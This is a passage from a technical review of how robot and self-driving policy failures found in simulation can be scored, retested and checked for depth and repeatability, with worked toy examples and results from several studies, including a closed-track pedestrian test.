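One conjecture is that training on the failures found so far removes broad regions first, which would make the failures of better policies increasingly brittle. In its favor, a few new examples in the middle of a block may teach the policy to handle most of it, whereas avoiding a strip may require finer movements than its cameras allow. But training tends to correct frequent mistakes, and with a 2 mm spread the strip causes most of the failures in the toy grasp. A single change in how the policy grasps, such as opening the gripper wider, might also remove the whole strip.

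The most direct evidence comes from An and colleagues, who collected new demonstrations in the riskiest grid cells and fine-tuned the policies on them. Failure rates fell by 40% to 85%, and the remaining failures were less clustered in eight of the nine combinations of policy and benchmark. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the failure rate fell from 31% to 16% and Moran's I from 0.86 to 0.28. After two more rounds, they were 10% and 0.22.

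This fits the conjecture, but the new demonstrations came from the places where failures clustered, so it is unsurprising that the clusters shrank. Moran's I also tends to fall when failures become rarer, because chance then accounts for more of the difference between cells. In the exception, π0.5 on the VLA-Arena benchmark, the remaining failures were slightly more clustered even though there were far fewer of them.

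Other evidence concerns the stage at which runs fail. In *PACE-Bench* (2026), 29% of OpenVLA's 110 failures happened while the robot was approaching the object or making contact. The stronger π0.5 failed only ten times, eight of them at the grasp or final placement and none during approach or contact. *APT* (2026) reports that its improved policy failed mainly at contact and placement, while all 20 failures of the comparison version of π0.5 involved misunderstood instructions. In the nut task, Ankile and colleagues' data collection method improved grasping most in the early rounds.

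Gross errors thus seem to become rarer as policies improve, leaving a larger share of contact errors, which are likely to have sharp boundaries. But *PACE-Bench* and *APT* compare different policies, not one policy before and after training on its failures. The stage at which a failure occurs also doesn't determine its depth. A policy that always holds the peg at the wrong angle fails at insertion from every starting position.

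Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, trained policies on their own successes and failures in a simulated copy of the workspace and then tested them on a real arm. With π0.5, average success over three tasks rose from 57% to 84% in familiar conditions. With new lighting, a new background and random object positions, it rose from 41% to 72%. The gain was larger in the unfamiliar conditions in five of six comparisons, as one would expect if training had removed broad failure regions. They did not map the failures that remained, so these may have been broad or narrow. (What they call the failure boundary is the point in a run after which the policy can no longer recover, not a surface in the space of scene parameters.)

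Training can also add failures. After fine-tuning on Q-DEG's scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 82% of the difficult scenes held back for testing, up from 38%. But success in the default scenes fell for all three policies, from 96.8% to 89.6% in the worst case. None of these studies measured the depth of failures before and after training, which a test of the conjecture would require.

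## Search objectives that reward deeper or more repeatable failures

An engineer who wants a failure that will recur on hardware can change what the search rewards. Common alternatives score how badly a run went, how often nearby scenes fail, how often the same scene fails, or whether the failure also occurs in a second simulator. Of these, only the failure rate of nearby scenes directly estimates the chance that the failure will recur on hardware.

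### Robustness and severity

Engineers often write a robot's task as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for requirements such as "the jar stays upright until the gripper lets go". From the formula and a finished run, a program computes the robustness ρ, which is negative for a failure. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (2018) builds this number from the smallest parts of the formula. If a quantity f has to exceed a limit c, the robustness is f − c. If that only has to happen at some point in the run, ρ is the largest value of f − c over the run, and if it has to hold throughout, ρ is the smallest. The search then solves

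minimize ρ(x) over all allowed scenes x.

*Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (Formica, Fan and Menghi, 2022) uses the example of a car that must stay below 120 mph for 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 118 mph has a robustness (ρ) of 2, and one that peaks at 135 mph has a ρ of −15. The paper's tool stops at the first negative value, which could be −0.1, so a search scored by robustness has to continue past the first failure to find severe ones.

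The size of ρ also depends on how the engineer writes the requirement. Corso and colleagues warn that a variable with large values can dominate the score. If a task limits both the jar's distance from its target in millimetres and its tilt in radians, a 30 mm miss counts 60 times as much as an excess tilt of 0.5 radians (29°), even if only the tilt spills the contents. Rescaling the variables helps, but requires knowing the range of each one.

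A robustness score can fail to reflect timing. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) describes ordinary robustness as a "vertical margin" between a signal and its specification. If a car must reach 80 km/h within 10 seconds and peaks at 100 km/h in that time, its robustness is 20 whether it reaches the peak early or at the last moment. The paper adds averaged operators to the logic so that the score also reflects timing.

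Severity can also mean harm, such as the speed of a collision, or a drop in the policy's success rate, as in the shape search by Goel and colleagues. Some tests have no graded outcome. Kim records success or failure and sorts the failures into missed grasps, lost grips, collisions and timeouts, with zero tolerance for collisions. An engineer could rank these types by seriousness, but that would not show how close a missed grasp came to succeeding.

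A severe failure may deserve attention even if it rarely recurs. But severity is a failure margin, and a search for large margins finds deep failures only if failures with larger margins also tend to be deeper.

### Why a large margin can be shallow

Suppose ρ varies smoothly with the scene parameters. Near a failing scene x, a small change δ gives

ρ(x + δ) ≈ ρ(x) + ∇ρ · δ,

where ∇ρ is the gradient, which points in the direction in which ρ rises fastest. The shortest change that brings ρ up to zero follows the gradient, so

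depth ≈ |ρ| / ‖∇ρ‖.

Suppose the robot has to put the jar within 20 mm of a mark but puts it 25 mm away, so the margin ρ is −5 mm. If moving the jar's starting position by 1 mm changes the final error by 0.5 mm, the depth is about 10 mm. If it changes the error by 10 mm, the depth is about 0.5 mm. Two failures with the same margin can therefore differ twentyfold in depth.

Let σ be the standard deviation of ρ when the scene varies by the physical deviation. If that deviation has no bias, the recurrence formula gives a probability of about Φ(|ρ|/σ) that a failure recurs. An engineer can estimate σ by running the policy in a few slightly altered copies of the scene, without computing a gradient. If the final error has a standard deviation of 2.5 mm across the copies, a failure that exceeds the limit by 5 mm recurs about 98% of the time.

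The approximation fails where the outcome jumps. In the toy grasp, suppose a finger in the rim strip knocks the jar 500 mm from its mark, so ρ is −480 mm, and a shift of 0.1 mm within the strip changes where the jar lands by 5 mm. The gradient is then 50 mm per millimetre, and the estimated depth is 9.6 mm. The true depth is at most 0.2 mm, because ρ jumps from about −480 mm to a positive value at the edge of the strip, and the gradient inside the strip does not reflect that jump.

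A flat score causes the opposite problem. Suppose that beyond 6 mm the gripper closes without lifting the jar, which stays 300 mm from its mark. Then ρ is −280 mm everywhere there and the gradient is zero, so the formula gives an infinite depth even at 6.1 mm, only 0.1 mm from success.

With these outcomes, a search for the lowest ρ returns a failure in the strip, where the jar travels farthest, and that failure recurs only 16% of the time. A search for the largest offset returns 10 mm, if that is the edge of the allowed range, and the failure there recurs almost every time. The searches return different "worst" failures because the first ranks them by outcome and the second by a property of the scene.

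*Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) plots robustness for an automatic transmission and another simulated system, and notes that the landscape can be both non-linear and non-convex. Even in a smooth system, then, the local slope may be a poor guide to where the nearest success lies, so running the altered scenes is safer than extrapolating from one of them.

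### Averaging over nearby scenes

A search can include those altered scenes in its score. Let F(x) be 1 if the policy fails in scene x and 0 if it succeeds, and let δ be a random draw from the expected physical deviation. The objective is

maximize R(x) = E[F(x + δ)],

where E is the average over δ. If the simulator is accurate and the draws match the laboratory's errors, R(x) is the probability that the failure recurs.

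This approach comes from work on adversarial examples. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call it expectation over transformation. Earlier adversarial images often stopped fooling the classifier when someone photographed them from another angle. Athalye and colleagues instead looked for a colour pattern that would fool the classifier on average over many views of an object. They maximized

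E[log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))],

where x is the original pattern, x′ is the altered one, and t is a random combination of viewpoint, lighting and other effects. The distance d measures how different the two patterns look, and λ sets how much that difference counts against x′.

They then made what they describe as the first physical adversarial objects, a 3D-printed turtle and a baseball. Because the printer reproduced colours inaccurately, they also included random colour errors in the average. In 100 photographs of each object, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82% of the time and correctly 2% of the time. It labelled the baseball an espresso 59% of the time and correctly 10% of the time. The classifier labelled unaltered prints correctly every time.

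This is good evidence that averaging over deviations can make a failure found in simulation also occur in the physical world, even with what the researchers call a crude approximation of rendering and photography. It is weaker evidence for robots, because the researchers made only two objects, could compute gradients through the classifier, and did not have to simulate contact.

For a pattern to keep working across a wider range of transformations, it generally had to be changed more, and the range could be so wide that no pattern would work. Similarly, in the toy grasp, a failure that recurs 90% of the time has to lie about 1.3 mm beyond the 6 mm limit when the reset error is 1 mm, and about 2.6 mm beyond it when the reset error is 2 mm. Ordinary use rarely takes the gripper that far.

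Averaging also hides narrow failure regions. For a strip of width w much narrower than the reset error s, R(x) peaks at about 0.4w/s. The rim strip is 0.4 mm wide, so with a 1 mm error its peak is 0.16, and a search for the highest R would never return it. Averaging can also help an optimizer, because the average over nearby runs rises gradually towards a broad failure region even when each run can only pass or fail.

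The result depends on choosing the right deviations. Athalye and colleagues offer no guarantee outside the distribution they averaged over. If the engineer assumes unbiased resets but the operator always places the jar 1 mm too far in the direction that favors success, a failure predicted to recur 90% of the time recurs only 61%.

A stricter version replaces the average with the worst case:

maximize over x the minimum of S(x + δ) over all |δ| ≤ r,

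where S is a severity score that is positive for failures and negative for successes. If this minimum is positive, every scene within r fails, so the depth is at least r. Checking it requires a second search around each candidate, this time for a success. The average is cheaper but can conceal a pocket of successes next to the scene.

### Repeating the same scene

When the policy or simulator is random, an engineer can search for the scene with the highest failure rate over n runs:

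maximize (1/n) Σ F(x, ωᵢ),

where ωᵢ stands for the random choices in run i. This rewards failures that do not depend on an unlucky draw. It does not necessarily reward depth, because every run starts from exactly the same scene. If the toy grasp is deterministic, an offset of 2.2 mm fails in 100 runs out of 100 in simulation, yet recurs 16% of the time on the table.

The value of repeated runs depends on which quantities change between them. Goel and colleagues randomize the starting poses, which covers one important part of the physical deviation but not errors in the object's shape. By contrast, Q-DEG gives no credit to a scene that fails all four runs, so it discards the most repeatable failures.

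A failure rate also stops being informative once it reaches 100%. Goel and colleagues report that in the drawer-opening task, deforming the object using hand-picked points immediately led to near-complete failure. The success rate then cannot guide a search towards deeper failures, and an engineer who wants to find them has to widen the deviations.

### Agreement between simulators

Another option is to require that a failure occur in more than one simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, built this into a search they call MultiSim. It looks for roads on which a lane-keeping system drives a car out of its lane, and each candidate road gets a list of scores:

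F(x) = (f₁(x), …, fⱼ(x), f_d(x), f_a(x)).

The scores f₁ to fⱼ measure how far the car strayed from the lane centre in each of j simulators. The search favours large deviations, small average differences between the simulators (f_d), and roads unlike those already found (f_a). Agreement alone would not indicate a failure, since simulators also agree when the car drives perfectly.

Researchers tested three lane-keeping systems with pairs of simulators from BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. Ten numbers defined each road, and a run failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres. After each search, they grouped the failing roads by curvature and number of turns, took up to three from each group, and ran each one five times in a simulator the search had not used. A failure counted as valid only if all five runs failed.

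| Method | Simulators used in the search | Unused simulators that had to agree | Valid failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSim | Two, together | One | 70% |
| Digital siblings (an earlier method) | Two separate searches, then cross-checks | One | 65% |
| Single simulator | One | Two | 47% |

The single-simulator searches faced a harder test because their failures had to recur in two new simulators. If each new simulator independently reproduced 69% of the failures, both would reproduce about 47% of them, so the stricter test could explain almost the whole gap. The comparison with digital siblings is fairer and shows an average advantage of five percentage points.

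The choice of simulator pair mattered more. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% and 98% of the failures were valid for two of the driving systems, but only 25% were valid for the third. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for that third system. An engineer who chose one pair in advance could easily have chosen a poor one for the system being tested.

Single-simulator searches generally found more failures in total, and for one driving system the Udacity search found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators. When re-running takes little time, an engineer can search in one simulator and filter the results afterwards. The experiments took about 1,395 hours, and Sorokin and colleagues tested none of the failures on a real car. Comparing simulators can expose an error in one physics engine, but not an error that all three share.

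Agreement between simulators is also only an indirect test of depth. Suppose a second simulator of the toy grasp makes the jar slightly wider, so that the rim strip runs from 2.5 to 2.9 mm and the outer limits lie at ±6.5 mm. The two strips no longer overlap, and the most likely shared failure is at 6.5 mm. If the strip had moved by only 0.2 mm, the grasp would still fail at 2.3 mm in both simulators, and requiring agreement would not remove this brittle failure. Whether agreement filters out shallow failures depends on how much the simulators differ, which need not match the reset error.

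### The toy grasp under each objective

The table compares the objectives when the offset in ordinary use has a standard deviation of 2 mm and the reset error is 1 mm. It assumes that the original simulator is accurate and that the search may use offsets up to 10 mm. The last column shows how likely the returned offset is in ordinary use, relative to an offset of 2.0 mm.

| Objective | Offset returned | Recurs on the table | Relative likelihood |
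|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely failure | 2.0 mm | 16% | 100% |
| Jar lands farthest from its mark | 2.0 to 2.4 mm | 16% | 80% to 100% |
| Largest offset, or highest failure rate nearby | 10 mm | over 99.9% | 0.0006% |
| Most likely failure in both simulators | 6.5 mm | 69% | 0.8% |
| Most likely scene that fails in at least 90% of nearby runs | 7.3 mm | 90% | 0.2% |
| Most likely scene with no success within 2 mm | 8.0 mm | 98% | 0.06% |

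The search for scenes that fail in at least 90% of nearby runs solves

maximize p(x) subject to R(x) ≥ 0.9,

where p is the probability density in ordinary use. It is a sensible way to choose a hardware test, since it avoids both the fragile failure at 2.0 mm and the extreme one at 10 mm. But it misses the rim strip, which causes 94% of the failures in ordinary use.

Lowering the threshold changes which problem the search finds. If R(x) only has to reach 0.1, the search returns about 1.2 mm. The grasp succeeds there in the simulator, but on the real table it fails about one time in ten because the reset error sometimes carries the gripper into the strip. These occasional failures are a good clue to why the robot drops jars.

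Better equipment can remove the conflict. With a fixture that holds the reset error to 0.1 mm, the search with the 90% threshold returns about 2.1 mm, which is inside the strip.

### What these objectives cost

Averaging multiplies the number of simulations. Testing 1,000 candidates with 20 altered scenes each takes 20,000 runs, but an engineer can stop testing poor candidates early. If the engineer drops a candidate at the robot's third success, a failure in the rim strip is dropped after three or four runs on average, because the robot succeeds in nearly every altered scene. Most of the runs then go to failures that are likely to recur.

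Athalye and colleagues saved computation by reusing up to 80% of their simulated viewpoints from one step to the next. This works because the geometry of a view does not depend on the colour pattern. But a robot's movements depend on the scene, so the policy has to run again whenever the scene changes.

Rewarding severity alone also pulls a search towards unrealistic tests. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TESTNAV*, using image, text and code models rather than robots. They combined four kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at six levels each and tested all 1,296 combinations. They then identified the best trade-offs, the combinations for which no other did more damage without altering the input more, or altered the input less without doing less damage.

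A search that rewarded only damage found these trade-offs slowly. Averaged over the whole search, it had found 19% to 38% of them, compared with about 50% for testing the combinations in random order. A search that rewarded both damage and realism averaged 65% to 73%. Rewarding realism alone did nearly as well, which suggests that many of the useful tests were mild.

Searches that score several objectives together usually aim for the Pareto front, the set of solutions that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, argue that this front is too thin to represent a failure region. With two objectives, the failures typically fill an area in the plane of scores, while the front is at most a curve along its edge, so even a perfect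 optimizer would return only the curve and miss the other failures.

They tested this on an automated parking system with a pedestrian crossing the car's path. The search varied the speeds of the car and the pedestrian and the moment the pedestrian set off, looking for close approaches at high speed. To map the actual failures, they simulated a grid of 15,625 scenes, of which 558 failed. They then measured the average distance from each known failure to the nearest one a search had found. A lower average means better coverage.

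In one comparison, with 2,000 simulations per method, the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found 89. But random search covered the failure region better, with an average distance of 0.073 over ten runs, compared with 0.231 for NSGA-II. The NSGA-II failures were close together, even though the comparison included every failure found during the search and not just the final front. Adding a reward for variety reduced the distance to 0.153, still about twice that of random search.

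The advantage in coverage shrank as failures became rarer. Under the strictest definition, 0.4% of the grid scenes failed. Random search found 10 failures in one run and NSGA-II found 111, and the difference in coverage was no longer statistically significant. If a policy fails once in 10,000 scenes, testing 2,000 random scenes would probably find no failures.

Some of the clustering may come from the problem rather than the algorithm. *Zoom, Don't Wander* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2026) found that, in more than 100 software optimization tasks, the best trade-offs made up about 0.6% of the configurations and lay close together in 85% of the datasets. Even an accurate search for the best trade-offs can therefore return hundreds of near-copies of one case, although these tasks did not test robots.

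A long list of severe failures is therefore poor evidence that a failure region is broad. An engineer can use a severity search to find the region, then sample scenes evenly around each cluster to see how far the region extends. The engineer can also use these samples to estimate R when choosing hardware tests, if they include deviations as small as the reset error.

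## Separating chance failures from boundary failures in simulation

Even if the simulator is accurate, a failure found in simulation can disappear on hardware for two reasons. The physical deviation may move the scene across the failure boundary, or the scene may fail only some of the time because the policy or the simulator is random. A few hardware trials aren't enough to distinguish these cases. In the toy grasp, the failure at 2.2 mm occurs in every simulated run but recurs on the table only 16% of the time. If a policy instead dropped the jar at random in 16% of grasps, wherever the jar stood, a failure found by the search would recur at the same rate. A more exact fixture would make the 2.2 mm failure recur reliably but would not affect the random drops.

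Let q(x) be the failure rate of scene x over repeated simulated runs, and let R(x), as before, be the average failure rate once the physical deviation has altered the scene. The probability that the robot succeeds on hardware is then

1 − R(x) = (1 − q(x)) + (q(x) − R(x)).

The first bracket is the part due to chance, which an engineer can measure without moving anything in the scene. The second is the part due to moving things in the scene. For the rim failure, the two parts are 0 and 0.84, and for the random drops, they are 0.84 and 0.

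### How often identical simulated tests disagree

Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it can both pass and fail without any change to the test or the program. Measured rates of flakiness differ greatly between simulators. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) tested lane keeping in the BeamNG simulator on flat roads without other traffic. Between 1% and 5% of their tests were flaky, depending on how they defined a failure, and they discarded those tests from their dataset.

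The rate is much higher in busier scenes. For *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator built on a game engine. Although they controlled the randomness of the driving policy, 40 scenarios (31.3%) gave inconsistent results. In one, the car met another at a four-way stop and got through safely in some runs but crashed or got stuck in others.

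Osikowicz and colleagues counted a scenario as inconsistent if the number of violations of any safety rule changed between runs, so the 31.3% can include scenarios that failed every time, with one collision in one run and two in the next. In the most erratic scenario, the car drove through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA reported anywhere from zero to five collisions. The figure can also miss scenarios that rarely fail, because a scenario with a 5% chance of failing passes all ten runs about 60% of the time.

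In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the same researchers used a newer version of CARLA and a different set of scenarios, and found that 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6%) were inconsistent. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driving policy, they found no inconsistent scenarios among 200 in the earlier study and 3 among 1,000 in the later one. Rates also varied widely across the five driving setups in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023). In the worst setups, 68% of tests were flaky by one definition and 74% by another, and rerunning the tests changed how many failures a search appeared to have found.

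Osikowicz and colleagues also compared the sensor readings and driving commands of repeated runs. The runs diverged in all 220 CARLA scenarios, and in 217 of them within the first three observations, which suggests that the simulator sets up each run slightly differently. In 124 scenarios, these differences never changed the recorded violations.

If runs start from different conditions, whether a failure counts as chance or boundary depends on what the engineer controls. Suppose a nearby car starts in a slightly different place each run, and its position isn't listed among the scene parameters. Any flips between success and failure that this causes will look like chance. Once the engineer records the car's position and holds it fixed, the same flips turn out to be boundary crossings.

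The policy can also be a source of randomness. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studied three systems that are random for different reasons. An elevator dispatcher uses a randomized optimizer inside a deterministic simulator. A small rover's behavior varies because of the physics engine, image-processing times and message delays. The third is a robot arm controlled by NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, a generative policy that turns random noise into movements, guided by camera images and a written instruction. From the same starting scene, the arm may grasp an object in one run and miss it in the next.

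Randomness in a policy carries over to the real robot, so a 20% failure rate caused by the policy's sampling should persist there. The same rate caused by the order in which a game engine runs its calculations may have no physical counterpart. To separate these sources, an engineer can, where the software allows it, vary the policy's random seed (the number that fixes its random choices) while holding the simulator's seed constant, and then do the reverse.

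### Selection by luck

A search looks at many scenes and keeps the worst results, so it also collects scenes that merely had bad luck. Suppose it tests 1,000 scenes with a failure rate of 20% and 5 scenes with a rate of 90%, runs each scene four times, and keeps those that fail every time. The expected numbers are

1,000 × 0.2⁴ = 1.6 and 5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.3.

About a third of the scenes selected because they failed every run are flukes. On average, a selected scene fails 67% of new runs. With only one run per scene, the share of flukes would be far higher, because the search would keep about 200 ordinary scenes and 4 or 5 bad ones.

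A bigger search raises the share of flukes unless it also finds more of the truly bad scenes. With 10,000 ordinary scenes and the same 5 bad ones, 83% of the scenes that fail four times out of four would be flukes.

Retesting fixes this with few extra runs, because only the selected scenes need it. In the original example, suppose the engineer runs each selected scene four more times and keeps it if at least three runs fail. The engineer then keeps about 3.1 of the 3.3 bad scenes and 0.04 of the 1.6 flukes. This takes about 20 extra runs, compared with more than 4,000 in the search. The four original failures can't count towards the retest, because a scene needed them to be selected.

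Graded scores have the same problem. If 1,000 scenes are equally bad but the measured miss varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 mm, the worst result will be about 32 mm worse than the average. A severity search would report the scene that produced it as its best find, but a second run of that scene would most likely give an ordinary miss.

### Fresh seeds, neighbours and bisection

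An engineer can separate the two causes with three kinds of rerun.

**Fresh seeds.** Rerunning the identical scene with new seeds estimates q(x), and more runs make the estimate more precise. If four fresh runs all fail, the 95% lower confidence bound on the failure rate is about 47%. The bound rises to 74% for ten failures out of ten and 90% for thirty out of thirty. Repeating a run with the same seed is also useful, because a different outcome shows that the seed does not control all the randomness, as in CARLA.

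**Neighbouring scenes.** Next, the engineer makes random changes to the scene, each within the size of the reset error, and runs the altered scenes, again with fresh seeds. Their failure rate estimates R(x), and the drop from q(x) to R(x) is the part of the failure rate due to the boundary. With 20 runs, a measured rate has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so a drop from 90% to 80% could be sampling noise, while a drop from 100% to 16% is too large to be noise.

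Running each neighbour at least twice helps distinguish chance failures from boundary failures. Suppose half of the neighbours' runs fail. If each neighbour either always fails or always succeeds, two runs of the same neighbour will always agree, and there must be a sharp boundary nearby. If every neighbour fails half the time, two runs will agree only half the time. The grid tests by An and colleagues did not establish which explanation was correct for cells in which about half the runs failed.

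To measure depth by bisection, the engineer runs the scene halfway between the failing scene and a succeeding one, keeps the half that still has a failure at one end and a success at the other, and repeats. In the toy grasp, the search starts with a failure at 8 mm and a success at 0 mm. The grasp succeeds at 4 mm and 6 mm and fails at 7 mm. After seven runs, the boundary lies within a 0.06 mm interval around 6 mm, so the depth is at most about 2 mm.

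Bisection gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest success, which may lie in another direction. From a failure at 2.3 mm, bisecting towards 0 gives a distance of 0.3 mm, although the failure strip ends only 0.1 mm away on the other side. If the boundary is flat, bisecting along a line at 60° to the shortest path gives twice the true distance. It therefore makes sense to bisect towards several successes in different directions.

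| Same scene, fresh seeds | Neighbouring scenes | Bisection | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always fails | Nearly always fail | Boundary several reset errors away | Deep failure |
| Nearly always fails | Often succeed | Boundary within about one reset error | Brittle failure |
| Sometimes fails | Fail about as often | No sharp boundary nearby | Chance failure, which more exact placement will not make repeatable |
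| Sometimes fails | Fail much more often | Failure rate passes 50% nearby | Scene at the edge of a worse region |
| Rarely fails | Rarely fail | Not needed | Probably a lucky find |

The fourth row is a reason to run a new search rather than a hardware test, because a nearby scene would make a better hardware test. A deep failure in the first row can still be a simulator error, which a second simulator may reveal.

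### Bisecting when outcomes are random

Bisection with one run per step is unreliable if the policy is random. If each run has a 10% chance of giving the less common outcome, seven steps will all go the right way only 48% of the time. Taking the majority result of five runs at each step raises this to 94%. Close to the boundary, where failure and success are almost equally likely, no reasonable number of runs will settle every step. The engineer can stop there and report a range in which the failure rate crosses 50%.

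Valle and colleagues faced this problem when they shortened long failing tests. Their method, delta debugging, works much like bisection in time. If the rover leaves the track near the end of a circuit, the program restarts it about halfway along the route to that point. If the rover still leaves the track, the program next starts it further along the route. If not, the program starts it further back. They group failures by type so that a different failure does not count as the original one. By default, each full check uses 30 runs.

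To save time, one version of the program moves on after a single run that looks like the original failure. It does the 30 runs later and goes back if they don't confirm the result. This was clearly faster in two of six elevator tests, one of three rover circuits and three of five robot-arm tasks. An engineer measuring depth could save runs the same way, by moving quickly towards the boundary and checking only the last few scenes thoroughly.

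If each check uses too few reruns, the shortened test may not reliably reproduce the failure. On one rover circuit, tests shortened with 10 runs per check reproduced the failure 56% of the time on average, compared with 100% for tests shortened with 30 runs per check. In the elevator tests, however, more runs did not consistently improve the results.

The shortened tests generally reproduced the failure more often than the originals, probably because separate runs had less time to diverge. This makes them useful for finding the cause. But a shortened rover test starts partway through the original drive, so its failure rate doesn't apply to the original scene. An engineer who uses that rate to estimate how often the failure will recur on hardware has to start the hardware test from the same later point.

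### BasinLens

*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds fresh-seed and neighbourhood tests into a search protocol called BasinLens. The protocol tests a world model's predictions, not a policy's task failures. A high score means the model predicted the future badly, but a robot might still complete the task.

The main experiments use PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block to a goal. Six numbers define a scene: the horizontal and vertical positions of the agent, the block and the goal. In the experiment that retested individual scenes, each search tried 32 scenes with eight seeds each and scored each scene by the average of its four largest prediction errors. The program also penalized scenes in which the block hardly moved. Retesting the scenes is important because a few unlucky seeds can easily inflate the average of the four largest errors.

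Shi and colleagues fixed the shortlist of scenes before retesting, so the new results could not change it. Otherwise an engineer could drop the scenes where the robot did well in the retest and report the rest, which would again select scenes partly by luck. Their 128 searches produced 27 different scenes, of which 24 completed the retest on 16 new seeds. The average risk, now based on the seven largest errors, was 1.31, compared with 1.19 for the default scene on the same seeds.

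The errors therefore did not come only from the choice of random seed. But the difference is only about 10%, and the comparison is with a single scene. Scenes chosen by other search methods were not retested, so the result doesn't show that BasinLens chooses better ones.

The neighbourhood test used a separate set of 3,510 scenes. For each of the eight worst scenes, it moved one coordinate at a time to the next value on a grid and ran the model with new seeds. The average risk was 1.25, compared with 0.61 around eight scenes with middling scores and 0.55 around eight random ones. These averages include the central scenes, but those are too small a share to explain the gap.

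The grid had only four values per coordinate, so each step covered about a third of the tested range. The results are good evidence that bad predictions extend over wide areas, but narrow gaps of good prediction could lie between the grid points. To judge whether a robot failure will recur, an engineer would need to run the same protocol with steps about the size of the reset error.

In another comparison, Shi and colleagues changed only the agent's starting position and ran both versions with the same 64 seeds. The predicted final distance between block and goal rose from an average of 0.94 times the initial distance to 1.11 times, and it was higher for 63 of the 64 seeds. Pairing runs by seed makes the effect of changing the starting position easier to see, provided the seed controls most of the randomness.

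### Flips that an average hides

Retesting individual scenes can also reveal changes that don't show up in the overall success rate. In one set of paired outcomes from LIBERO-MAX, a robot benchmark, 66 cases went from success to failure and 67 went from failure to success, so the number of successes rose by only one even though 133 outcomes had changed.

Chance could produce numbers like these. If 400 scenes each fail 20% of the time at random, running the unchanged set twice turns about 64 successes into failures and about 64 failures into successes. A real difference between the paired conditions could also produce such numbers by moving some scenes into the failure region and others out of it. We cannot tell from the two counts alone how much each cause contributed.

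An engineer can measure how many flips chance produces by running one condition twice with fresh seeds. If there are again about 133, chance can explain the original total. If there are only 20, most of the original flips reflect a real difference between the conditions, and running each scene repeatedly under both can show which scenes it affected. A scene that fails in nine of ten runs under one condition and one of ten under the other has almost certainly changed, even if the benchmark's average is the same.

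## What happened when simulated failures were run on hardware

### A driving test on a closed track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early driving experiment that tested failures from a simulator on a real car at a closed track. The car used driving software from January 2019, so the experiment is weak evidence about current systems. But the paper lists the result of every track run, so readers can see how often each failure recurred.

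In the test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. Three numbers define a case: the delay between the car setting off and the pedestrian starting to walk (7 to 15 seconds), the distance the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres), and the length of the stop (1 to 3 seconds). A run fails if the car's centre comes within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a run can fail without a collision.

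Fremont and colleagues drew 1,294 cases at random, without an optimizer, and 2% of them failed in simulation. The bound on depth for random samples implies that failures this rare lie, on average, at most about 15% of a parameter's range past the boundary. For the pedestrian's start time, that is 1.2 seconds. A careful team can time a pedestrian more precisely than that, so the bound does not show whether the failures were brittle.

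The team then chose seven cases to run on the track. Two were failures from the main cluster of failing cases. Three had succeeded in simulation but lay close to failures, and the team thought imprecise equipment might make them fail on the track. The last two had succeeded in simulation, as had all the cases near them. In the table, the simulated safety margin is the closest simulated distance minus 2.5 metres, so a negative margin means failure.

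| Case | Simulated safety margin | Track runs that failed | Closest approach on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | −0.27 m | 2 of 4 | 2.06 to 6.19 m |
| Failure 2 | −0.59 m | 3 of 4 | 1.58 to 3.24 m |
| Near failures 1 | 1.55 m | 0 of 2 | 7.20 to 7.89 m |
| Near failures 2 | 2.28 m | 0 of 5 | 3.40 to 14.38 m |
| Near failures 3 | 3.35 m | 1 of 3 | 1.94 to 6.36 m |
| Safe neighbours 1 | 2.95 m | 0 of 3 | 2.79 to 8.50 m |
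| Safe neighbours 2 | 3.45 m | 0 of 2 | 6.36 to 9.00 m |

Cases that failed in simulation failed again on hardware in 5 of 8 runs, while the other cases failed in 1 of 15. If all the runs were independent and equally likely to fail, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The simulator therefore identified cases that were more likely to fail on hardware.

But neither failure was reliably repeatable. If the first had been deep enough to recur in 98% of runs, it would have disappeared in two or more of four runs only about once in 400 such tests. The closest approach also varied between track runs by more than the simulated margins. Its standard deviation was about 1.9 metres for the first failure, which had a margin of 0.27 metres, and 0.7 metres for the second, which had a margin of 0.59 metres.

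Among the cases that had succeeded in simulation, only one hardware run failed. That case had a failing neighbour and a simulated safety margin of 3.35 metres, more than the 2.95 metres of a case with safe neighbours. A failing neighbour may therefore be a better warning than a small margin, but the evidence is a single run. If all 15 runs had been equally risky, there would still have been a two-in-three chance that the one failure came from the ten runs of cases with failing neighbours. The case with the 2.95-metre margin also came within 29 cm of failing in one of its three runs.

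### Why the track failures did not always recur

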